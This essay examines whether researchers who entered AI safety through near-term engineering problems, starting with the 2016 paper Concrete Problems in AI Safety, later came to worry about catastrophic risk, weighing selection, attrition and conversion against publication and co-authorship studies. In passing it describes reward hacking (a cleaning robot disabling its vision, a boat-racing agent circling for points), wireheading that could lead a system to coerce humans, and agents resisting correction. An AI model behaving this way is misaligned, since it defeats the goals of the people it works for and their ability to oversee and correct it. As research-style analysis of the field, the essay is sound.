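# Did researchers who entered AI safety through near-term engineering problems come to worry about catastrophe?

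## What the engineering framing was and what sharing the concern would mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers use the term mainly for work on catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The most serious kind is existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the work that keeps aircraft and bridges from failing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes both ideas as current trends and rejects both in favour of a broader definition that also includes bias, misinformation and privacy.

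In the mid-2010s the best-known warnings about AI concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in all fields, the subject of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many of the people who built machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) were unmoved. From about 2016 some advocates tried another approach, the engineering framing. They presented AI safety as a set of technical problems in present machine learning systems, and did not rest the case on superintelligence or extinction. Many supporters of this framing hoped that it would also win researchers over to work on catastrophic risk. The question is whether the researchers who came for the practical problems did come to worry about catastrophe.

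### The cleaning robot and its five problems

The best-known statement of the engineering framing is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in June 2016. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot, and they sorted the ways it could go wrong by the stage of design at which the mistake is made.

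Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no incentive to steer round a vase in the way, so it may cause a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can collect the reward by disabling its own vision or covering the mess up, which is reward hacking. In other cases the designer knows the right objective, but it is impractical to check it often. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, yet it cannot ask the office staff about every object. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the task of getting by on so little human feedback scalable oversight.

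The last two problems arise from learning. Safe exploration means letting the robot experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means that a robot trained on a factory floor should recognise that an office is different and not use harsh chemicals there. Amodei and colleagues asked that the system often perform well on unfamiliar data and detect when it is performing badly.

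"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed small experiments that a doctoral student could run without holding an opinion about superintelligence. For side effects, a researcher could build a toy world with a block to move and several vases, change the layout every time, and see whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. For oversight, one could take a simple control task such as balancing a pole, reveal the reward on a random tenth of the attempts, and measure how much more slowly the agent learns. For distributional shift, one could build a speech recogniser that still estimates its own uncertainty accurately when it hears noise or an unfamiliar accent.

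"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoided relying on extreme scenarios. The paper said in its introduction that "one need not invoke" them to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision. In a survey of related efforts, it listed Bostrom's circle under "Futurist Community" and distinguished its own empirical work from theirs. It concluded that small accidents were a very concrete threat and that larger ones were "more difficult to gauge".

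The larger worry does appear in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though not prominently. Under reward hacking, the paper discusses wireheading, in which a system tampers with whatever computes its reward, and notes that where a human is part of that mechanism, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm the human. It also presents its approach as helping with long-term risks as well as short-term ones. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". So the framing left the question of catastrophe open, whatever its authors privately expected, and a researcher could take up the agenda without answering it. Many did take it up, or at least cited it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which tests three of the problems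 against real-world cases, calls the list a commonly cited taxonomy.

### The audience in 2016

The paper came out in the middle of a series of White House workshops on AI. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn (2016) reported that many speakers at the first two workshops wanted to focus on short-term concerns. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, opened by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks) and that jobs and privacy should come first. After watching the whole series, Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript*, a recorded conversation with Dario Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, that some speakers were adamant that talks should cover only short-term issues. But when those speakers discussed their own research, they kept raising control, transparency and bias,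 which Conn thought also mattered for advanced AI.

The period's most famous line came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said in an interview (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*) that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He granted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. His reasoning was narrower than the plain dismissal that the comparison is often taken for. Ng, who was more worried about job losses, repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng did not object to other people forming committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one.

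People with that kind of objection could still support safety work under another description, as letters that organisations sent to the White House that summer show. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects extracts from them. It was published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. The AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but in the same letter it asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". X, Google's sister laboratory for experimental products, endorsed the five problems as the right ones for making better and safer products. The Oxford institute of Bostrom, the leading theorist of superintelligence, recommended two of the five, scalable oversight and reward hacking, because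 it saw special promise in them for long-term concerns.

The government reached a similar position. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) judged it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence broadly within twenty years, and advised that long-term fears should have little impact on current policy. It added that the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. If that is true of policy, it may also be true of much research, in which case a researcher's choice of topic is weak evidence of whether they share those fears.

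Etzioni welcomed the paper's agenda without sharing the concern behind it. In the conversation that Conn introduced, Amodei told Baum that the paper had gone down very well even with sceptics, and cited Etzioni's verdict in the press: "These are the right people asking the right questions." But Etzioni told GeekWire the same year that existential risk was "just way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely than AI to annihilate life. Karnofsky (2016) also welcomed the agenda, but he was worried about advanced AI. His *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a short notice for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to judge whether those risks were tractable.

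The gap in outlook was still there more than five years after the paper. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its co-authors, returned to it in January 2022 in *More Is Different for AI*, which contrasts an "Engineering" approach, based on current systems, with a "Philosophy" approach that reasons about the limit of very advanced ones. Steinhardt put the median machine learning researcher's sympathy for the Philosophy approach at roughly zero. That is one insider's impression, not a survey, but he had spent a decade in the field.

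### Four meanings of sharing the concern

"Worried about catastrophe" can describe several states of mind and several kinds of conduct. The weakest is accepting that an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. One common argument is that people may build machines far more capable than themselves and fail to give them the intended aims, and that such machines could then do irreparable damage. A researcher may find no gap in this reasoning but doubt a premise, thinking that nobody will build such machines for centuries. Ng's remarks come close to this position.

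A researcher can accept the logic of the argument for catastrophe without assigning catastrophe a notable probability. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of such machines this century at 50%, the chance that their makers then fail to control their aims at 30%, and the chance that this failure ends in catastrophe at 40%. The product is 6%, which most people would call alarming. A colleague who follows the same argument but puts each step at 10% arrives at 0.1%. They agree about the logic, but it would be misleading to say that they share a concern.

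A person can also change their research because of the danger. Studying robustness or oversight doesn't by itself show this motive, since plenty of researchers would do it anyway, to improve products or out of curiosity. And a person can say publicly that the danger is real, for example by signing a statement or giving an interview.

What researchers believe about catastrophic risk can easily differ from what they work on and what they say in public. One researcher might build software that flags medical scans unlike the ones it learned from. She finds the argument for catastrophic risk valid and, after some thought, puts the probability at 5%. She continues the same research, which she chose years earlier to help patients, and never mentions the risk in public because her department would think it eccentric. An anonymous survey would count her as concerned, but her publications and the signatures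 on an open letter would suggest that she is not. A colleague might have moved to reward hacking because a grant paid for it. He opens his papers with a sentence about catastrophic risk to please the funder, but privately thinks the idea is absurd. His publications would wrongly suggest that he is concerned.

The probability is the closest of the four to the ordinary meaning of "worry". A change of research or a public statement is good evidence of worry when the person gives something up to make it, and weaker evidence when it also brings money or is fashionable.

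### Why the question is causal

Even if the scan researcher's 5% is new, and she held no such view before a safety workshop introduced her to the field, the engineering framing may not have produced it. Nobody can observe what she would have believed without the framing. She might never have thought about catastrophe. She might have read Bostrom's book instead and become worried sooner, or found it so outlandish that she dismissed the subject for good. Or progress in AI might have alarmed her wherever she worked. The framing's effect is the difference between what she believes now and what she would have believed without it, and that difference could be negative.

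A safety community can be full of worried people for several reasons. One is conversion, in which people enter safety work with little or no concern and develop real concern later. Another is selection, in which people who are already concerned choose the work, or employers and funders choose them for it. A third is attrition, in which people leave the field. If the unconcerned leave faster, average concern among those who remain rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

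Selection, attrition and conversion can produce similar results, as a made-up department of 100 researchers shows. Twenty of them are worried about catastrophe, and a new safety group recruits 15 of the worried and 5 of the others. In the group 75% are worried, compared with about 6% of the 80 researchers outside it, and selection accounts for the whole gap. If 4 of the 5 unworried members then leave for other projects, the share rises to 94% through attrition alone. If the group had instead recruited a fair cross-section, 4 worried and 16 unworried, and 11 of the unworried had changed their minds, the share would also be 75%, but mostly through conversion. A survey of the group on a single day could not show whether selection or conversion had produced the 75%.

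Following the same people over time is better because it shows who changed their minds and who left. But people who began to worry about catastrophe after entering the field may have done so for other reasons. A fair test would also need to follow similar people who stayed outside the field, to show how much opinion was changing anyway. The engineering framing could still have mattered if the people it attracted were already worried. A respectable set of technical problems may have let them work on their worry within ordinary machine learning, which would affect the field even if it changed nobody's beliefs.

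There are three rival accounts of what happened. The first is that practical safety work led researchers to worry about catastrophe. The second is that the engineering framing built a field of safety research, but one with other concerns. The third is that the people in the field who worry about catastrophe were already worried before they entered it.

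## The view that practical safety work led researchers to worry about catastrophe

Proponents of the first account argue that concern about catastrophe can grow out of ordinary technical work. They say that most machine learning researchers distrust speculation and like problems they can measure, so asking them to accept an argument about extinction before offering them anything to work on puts the hardest part first. They think it is better to start with a fault that researchers already recognise in their own systems. As the systems become more powerful, the fault becomes more serious, and by then the researchers know people who have thought about where it could lead.

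Baum (2018) set out much of this reasoning in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Baum recommended that people who want AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work should emphasise near-term issues, such as the safety of medical AI and self-driving cars, because it is easier to interest researchers in those. Researchers who take an interest in such effects are likely to reflect on ethics, and some will then consider what we owe to future generations. Many of the people worried about long-term AI had reached that position by considering this obligation.

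Baum also described a route that doesn't require such reflection. Baum argued that norms can last, so researchers who are used to caring about the effects of current AI will still care when systems that are now far off are in use. As evidence that norms last, Baum cited those against slavery and racism, but had no data on AI researchers.

### The steps and their assumptions

On this view, a researcher begins with a tractable problem, such as making a speech recogniser cope with unfamiliar accents. This assumes that a lack of workable problems had kept people out, for which there is some evidence. In an interview about a year after he joined OpenAI (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*), Amodei said that many colleagues were interested in safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He said he had been trying to change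 this with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a follow-up paper. But these colleagues already cared about safety to some degree, so giving them concrete problems could have changed their research without changing their beliefs.

In the 2016 conversation that Conn introduced, Amodei similarly attributed many of the doubts of sceptics like Etzioni to vagueness about how anyone would work on long-term risk. Etzioni welcomed the concrete agenda, but it did not remove his doubts.

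The researcher then notices that the problem gets worse as systems grow stronger. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a program that earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In a system that runs part of the economy, a similar gap between the score and the designers' intention could do great damage before anyone corrected it. Amodei saw no reason in principle why the extreme case, the destruction of humanity, could not happen, though he disagreed with those who thought it the likely outcome.

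Practical safety work leads a researcher to worry about catastrophe only if the problem grows as systems become more capable and the researcher extrapolates from it. Amodei told Wiblin that a speech recogniser generalises better once its training data includes enough different accents. Someone who spent five years on accents might therefore watch the problem shrink and conclude that progress makes systems safer. Researchers can also get used to a flaw. Generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, tended to leave out whole classes of images, but researchers kept developing them, perhaps because the images they did produce looked so good.

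Next, the researcher meets colleagues who worry about catastrophe and respects them as engineers. This respect might matter because, as Baum (2017) argued in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, rules from outside can provoke resistance, while norms within the community, respected messengers and well-chosen framing can make researchers want to build beneficial systems. Baum relied on examples from other areas, such as environmental protection, because little research existed on how to promote beneficial AI.

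However, researchers who worry about catastrophe may not mix much with those who don't. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, observed that near-term and long-term problems often attract different kinds of people. Someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study algorithmic bias, and someone who cares most about the long-term future is more likely to study superintelligence. Still, Krakovna called people who care about the safety of current systems and people who care about the safety of future ones "natural allies". The two groups share some problems, including interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a model fail).

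Colleagues can also make researchers less worried. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a magazine essay, a machine learning researcher recalls already knowing the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assuming that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, the essayist decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

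That judgement supports the last step, in which the researcher becomes receptive to the larger argument. The assumption is that unfamiliarity, embarrassment or fear for their reputation had held the researcher back. If the essay is right about the profession, a few years among respectable colleagues who take the risk seriously could remove those obstacles. That experience would do less to persuade a researcher who has thought about the argument and rejects one of its premises.

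Few people need to complete all the steps for the strategy to be worthwhile. Suppose that 100 unconcerned researchers take up practical safety problems, 60 of them come to believe their problem grows as AI becomes more capable, 30 of those get to know worried colleagues, and 12 of those accept the larger argument. Most entrants would remain unconcerned, but the same rate among 5,000 entrants would produce 600 worried researchers.

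### Research that is useful now and later

This path depends on problems that ordinary machine learning researchers respect and that also matter for very powerful systems. Jeff Kaufman, who spent most of July 2017 evaluating the risk from AI smarter than humans, summarised Amodei's position in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei thought that the research most valuable for safety also helps substantially with today's problems, and that people can do it in the same way as any other machine learning research. He wanted the work to be worth doing even for someone who gave no thought to long-term safety, because practical use gives researchers feedback and so makes the work more likely to help in the long run.

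Amodei's main example concerned goals. An intelligent system has to predict its environment, act on the predictions, and pursue complex goals. Most research had gone into prediction and action, since the goal is easy to state in many tasks, such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting. Amodei feared that these abilities would get far ahead of the ability to specify goals, and that people would then build artificial general intelligence with little practice at telling a system what they wanted. He thought the danger was greater if such systems came soon, because research on goals would have less time to catch up.

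The follow-up paper, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, was an attempt to start catching up. In the method it describes, a person watches two short video clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. From many choices, a model learns to predict the person's judgement, and the system uses that prediction as its reward. The person compares more clips mainly where the model's predictions are uncertain. The method suits tasks such as holding a conversation, where nobody can write the goal as a formula, so it has an obvious commercial use as well as relevance to powerful systems.

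Kaufman asked why altruists should do such work if industry also wants systems that follow instructions. Amodei replied that research on transparency and safety is more valuable in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. He added that there were far more promising directions than researchers, so what gets explored depends heavily on what researchers find interesting. A change of belief could therefore matter a good deal, since a researcher who has become worried about catastrophe may choose differently among equally publishable projects.

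In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, his September 2017 conclusion, Kaufman remained undecided about whether AI risk should have high priority. But he had only heard the practical case and had not spent years doing the research, which is what this account says changes people's minds.

### A safety culture for the whole field

In an opinion published in the Alignment Newsletter, Dan Hendrycks called for over a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety. Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce the risks of AI. He wrote that the main discussions could not stay within effective altruism, a relatively small movement for doing the most good possible, from which much of the early interest in AI catastrophe came. He thought agendas that concerned only artificial general intelligence would never attract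 enough researchers. He wanted problems that could build a community gradually, and warned that researchers who had not already learned to deal with existing risks would be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author developed these ideas into what they called a pragmatic approach to reducing existential risk. They meant it to complement existing safety research, much of which was too theoretical for many people to join. Researchers would break distant goals into small problems with measurable results, and would check that their solutions did not make AI more capable in general.

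The two also wanted machine learning to acquire a safety culture, meaning shared habits and expectations that make people take hazards seriously. They cited Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several high-risk industries and regards safety culture as the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. At the time, they wrote, many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at the mention of safety, and starting with superintelligence could backfire. They thought money alone would not recruit leading researchers, who were motivated more by interesting problems and were likely to ignore complaints from people who had contributed little to the field. They therefore planned to begin with well-defined tasks, funding, workshops and prizes, and to try to make safety a general norm later.

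As part of the plan, Hendrycks and his co-author argued that building highly reliable systems trains researchers to consider rare, extreme failures in a way that improving average accuracy does not. Practical work could plausibly prepare someone for the idea of catastrophe this way, but a researcher who learns to look for rare failures in medical scanners may not apply that habit to other systems.

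They also saw a danger that researchers would move in the opposite direction. When research is only indirectly connected to existential risk, people who began it because of that risk may come to care about the intermediate goals instead. They therefore wanted researchers and funders motivated by existential risk to maintain the field and keep its work relevant. Successful recruiting would make that harder. If a third of all machine learning researchers worked on safety but few of them worried about existential risk, a newcomer would mostly meet colleagues who did not share that concern.

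### Preparing people for the argument

Supporters of safety work discussed the same strategy online after a small pilot study in which machine learning researchers rated introductory readings. The researchers tended to prefer technical readings by other machine learning researchers. One person in the discussion argued for introducing the subject in the least controversial way possible, using material that fits readers' existing views but has implications they have not yet considered. After thinking about those implications for a few months or a year, readers might be more receptive to arguments about existential risk, or might even come up with those arguments themselves.

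Another participant expected much less, predicting that a typical researcher who read the uncontroversial material would carry on as before. The participant thought a researcher who watched an explicit talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophe, and that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is a real research area. If that is right, more people like the uncontroversial introduction because they have to accept less to agree with it.

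A more serious objection was about honesty. Choosing arguments for how well they persuade works equally well for true and false conclusions, so someone who wanted researchers to dismiss the risk could do it too. The participant who had proposed gradual introductions replied that the proposal didn't involve saying anything untrue, and that people who doubted the risk were welcome to use the same approach on those who believed in it. Directing people's attention to a topic also leaves them free to reject the advocate's conclusion, unlike pressing them to accept it.

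The reply answers the charge of deception, provided that advocates do not hide the conclusion they hope the reader will reach. It is a weaker answer to the worry about truth, because a reader who sees only the most agreeable considerations has a biased sample of the evidence, even if each one is accurate. If gradual introductions did make researchers more worried, that would show that the method persuades people, but the case for the risk would still need separate evidence.

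### Changed beliefs and useful research

Defences of the engineering framing often claim both that it changes what researchers believe about catastrophe and that it produces research that helps to prevent catastrophe, whatever the researchers believe. Baum's 2018 paper separates these claims. It treats the spread of social norms as one opportunity and technical research as another, and gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of research that people could support whether they were more concerned about near-term or long-term effects.

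When Amodei explained his strategy to Wiblin, he talked mostly about the research. He wanted "a thread running from long term to short term things", meaning that he would find fundamental problems, work on their present versions, and update the techniques as systems became more powerful. This strategy could succeed without changing anyone's opinions. Some colleagues told him that the result was just machine learning and that they could not see its connection to artificial general intelligence. Amodei accepted that they might be right, and said that in that case he would be happy to have done ordinary machine learning.

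The claim about research could also be wrong, because future systems may differ so much from present ones that today's techniques no longer apply. Either claim can be true without the other. Engineers who aren't worried about catastrophe might develop a method that later prevents one, and researchers might become deeply worried while working on techniques that soon become obsolete.

### What the view predicts

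If practical safety work leads researchers to worry about catastrophe, those who were unconcerned when they entered the field should become more concerned the longer they work in it. Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when they joined a robustness group should, on average, give a higher figure three years later. Their estimates should also rise more than those of similar researchers who spent the same years in a field such as machine translation. Their career histories should show that they were interested in the technical problems before they began to worry.

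If the work itself persuades people, researchers who study reward hacking should become more worried than those whose problem shrinks as training data grows, even in departments where nobody talks about catastrophe. If colleagues persuade them, two researchers working on the same problem in different laboratories should come to differ in how worried they are, depending on who their colleagues are. The engineering framing would then matter mainly because it brings people together, and other ways of inviting them might work just as well.

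The timing should differ too. Gradual introductions should have an effect within about a year, but lasting norms might have none until very capable systems exist. By then, those systems could be alarming people who have never worked on safety. Norms could explain the difference only if researchers with a background in safety became worried sooner than others, or in greater numbers.

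## The view that it created a safety field with other concerns

On the second account, the engineering framing brought many researchers into safety work largely without changing what they thought about catastrophe. They took up robustness, interpretability and oversight because the problems were interesting or useful, and most of them kept treating the work as a way to make present systems more reliable. People who hold this view disagree about whether that outcome is bad.

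Those who regret this mostly want more work on catastrophic risk. Gates and Burns's *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022) was a pilot study of introductory readings. One reader of the study noticed that some of the best-liked pieces emphasized existential risk the least, and feared that gentle introductions might persuade more people but lead them to topics with little bearing on that risk. This would be worse than the outcome another reader predicted, in which the typical researcher carries on as before, because researchers who take up marginal topics in the name of safety use grants and supervisors' time as well as the advocates' effort.

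In the same discussion, Gates replied that nobody had data on what researchers think after reading different kinds of material. Gates added that the disagreement depended partly on whether researchers need to have existential risk in mind to make useful progress on alignment. If Amodei was right that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems, researchers often don't need to, and there is less to regret.

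### The case for a broader field

Others think AI safety ought to be a field with many concerns. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the idea that safety work necessarily involves taking existential threats seriously. They fear this idea may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it from another angle, and may mislead the public into thinking that safety is only about doomsday. They also expect people who reject predictions of extinction to resist safety measures associated with those predictions. They would rather treat AI safety as the latest branch of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, though they accept that existential risk remains an important subject. *What Is AI Safety?* defines the field similarly broadly, to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, an engineer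 who improves medical scanners is working on a safety concern rather than an "other" one.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, applied the argument to policy. People may never agree on the probability of extinction, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence, and replied that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew into today's airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This reply will not satisfy someone who fears extinction, because nobody could learn from that failure.

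The other objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh thought such talk does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and that visible short-term benefits can help sustain investment in research on long-term risk. Many supporters of the engineering framing hoped for something similar in 2016, but the funding could arrive without any engineer becoming more worried about catastrophe.

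### The review of 383 papers

To find out what safety researchers work on, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. They also followed citations outwards from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They found 2,666 papers in the indexes and another 117 through citations.

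The two then screened the papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons. This left 383, about one in seven. They sorted these into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common.

| Type of risk | What the papers study |
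|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Models that fail on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems that people cannot inspect or understand; breaches of privacy and ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Mistaken requirements, poor modelling choices, slow retraining |
| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while they learn |
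| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to cause failure; poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that modify themselves or resist correction; existential risk |

The papers that directly discuss existential risk are only part of the smallest group. They offer theoretical arguments about how malevolent or superintelligent AI could emerge and how people might contain it. The review does not give a separate percentage for them, but Kasirzadeh later wrote that "only a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Roughly two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk. The most common method was an algorithm that its designers had tested experimentally, such as a classifier that tolerates wrong labels in its training data.

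The number of papers per year grew from 2016, the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning (the use of large neural networks) explains part of the growth. Engineers would have studied noisy data and changing conditions anyway, so their review can't show that the engineering framing created this literature.

### From papers to beliefs

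The review shows that there is a large peer-reviewed literature on making AI safe and that little of it discusses extinction. It is much weaker evidence of what the researchers believe, because the topics they study may not match their worries. The review's category of control enforcement includes wireheading and mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a system that is itself an optimiser, perhaps with a different goal. Both ideas often appear in arguments about catastrophe, but a paper can address either one without mentioning extinction.

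Many safety abstracts do not mention any harm, so an abstract that omits extinction is weak evidence of what its author worries about. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mainly studied the neglect of harm to Black people, which no safety abstract named, but they also found that 37% of safety abstracts presented no harm at all.

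Silva and Oduro defined safety more narrowly than the review had, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classed general reliability work separately. Even so, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) made up 72%.

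The two describe the 1.3% as the share of research on catastrophic risk. This is probably too low, because they gave each paper a single main topic, and someone who fears losing control of AI might well work on interpretability or scalable oversight, neither of which is in the 1.3%. Still, the figure shows that work on the most direct threats was rare at the main conferences, even under a definition of safety that favoured such work.

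Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search missed most preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the debate about catastrophe takes place. Their search also ended before the field's fastest growth. In Silva and Oduro's data, the yearly number of safety papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025.

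Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) later filled part of this gap in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic and MIRI, to the original 383, though they still left out blog posts. They compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main conferences on AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Robustness was still the most common kind of remedy in the safety papers, but "catastrophic" was among the words that most clearly distinguished them from the ethics papers. A distinctive word can still be rare, so this doesn't show that most of the added papers were about catastrophe. However, a search limited to academic indexes clearly gives a partial picture of the field.

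### Suspicion and separate institutions

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". These remarks support the claim that a close association with extinction puts researchers off, which can't be tested by counting papers. But Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students, so the association has not kept newcomers away lately.

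Many researchers who worry about catastrophe have also shown little interest in academic publishing. Krueger wrote in 2023 that those outside universities tended to give three reasons for avoiding machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might feel unable to spend time writing. If Hilton is right, the most worried researchers are among the least likely to appear in a review of peer-reviewed work.

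Commercial caution may also hide some concern. A former OpenAI employee described a large internal review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Catastrophe-focused research also has its own funders. Government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so many organisations rely on donors with ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for AI that could transform society. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small group of similar donors pays for much of the training of new alignment researchers, including the MATS programme, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors.

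In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe how these institutions reinforce one another. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority) have formed a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members meet through web forums and career advice, forecast the progress of AI, circulate research papers and run prize competitions.

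This community is older than the engineering framing. Ahmed and colleagues trace it to the early 2000s, and MIRI was already more than a decade old in 2016. The reasons Krueger reported also have nothing to do with how anyone presented safety to machine learning researchers. The networks are therefore a better explanation than the framing for why research on catastrophe developed apart from academic machine learning. The framing was partly an attempt to connect the two, and they might have been further apart without it.

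It may still have helped the separation last. A researcher who can do respected safety work without discussing extinction has less reason to read the forums or apply to the donors. No study has measured this effect, and it would be hard to separate from people's tendency to work with those they already know.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related separation, between safety and ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on one or both subjects from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only their safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only their ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They then labelled the authors by their papers and mapped the co-authorships of the 4,564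 who had at least two papers.

They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors with the same label. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if they assigned the labels at random. The separation is therefore real but incomplete, since 51% of the authors in the network were "mixed".

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the two groups depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few people write with very many others.

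Separation of this kind is common in AI research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, reports that in a typical month there were only 23% to 37% as many papers with both academic and industry authors as random mixing would produce. Disagreement about extinction isn't needed to explain this gap.

Safety and ethics share many topics, so Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual. Consistent with this, the 2026 study by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the texts of safety and ethics papers have grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, although AI writing tools may have made all papers sound more alike. Neither study measured the influence of funding.

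People draw conflicting recommendations from the co-authorship figures. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and mixed reviewer panels, while *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses their results to recommend separate tracks with specialist reviewers.

The division within safety between people who worry about catastrophe and people who do not is more important for assessing the engineering framing. The co-authorship study cannot show this division because its "safety" label covers robustness and explainability as well as loss of control. An engineer who studies noisy data and a colleague who fears extinction would both count as safety researchers. The data also begin in 2020, too late to compare with the years before the framing.

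### Predictions

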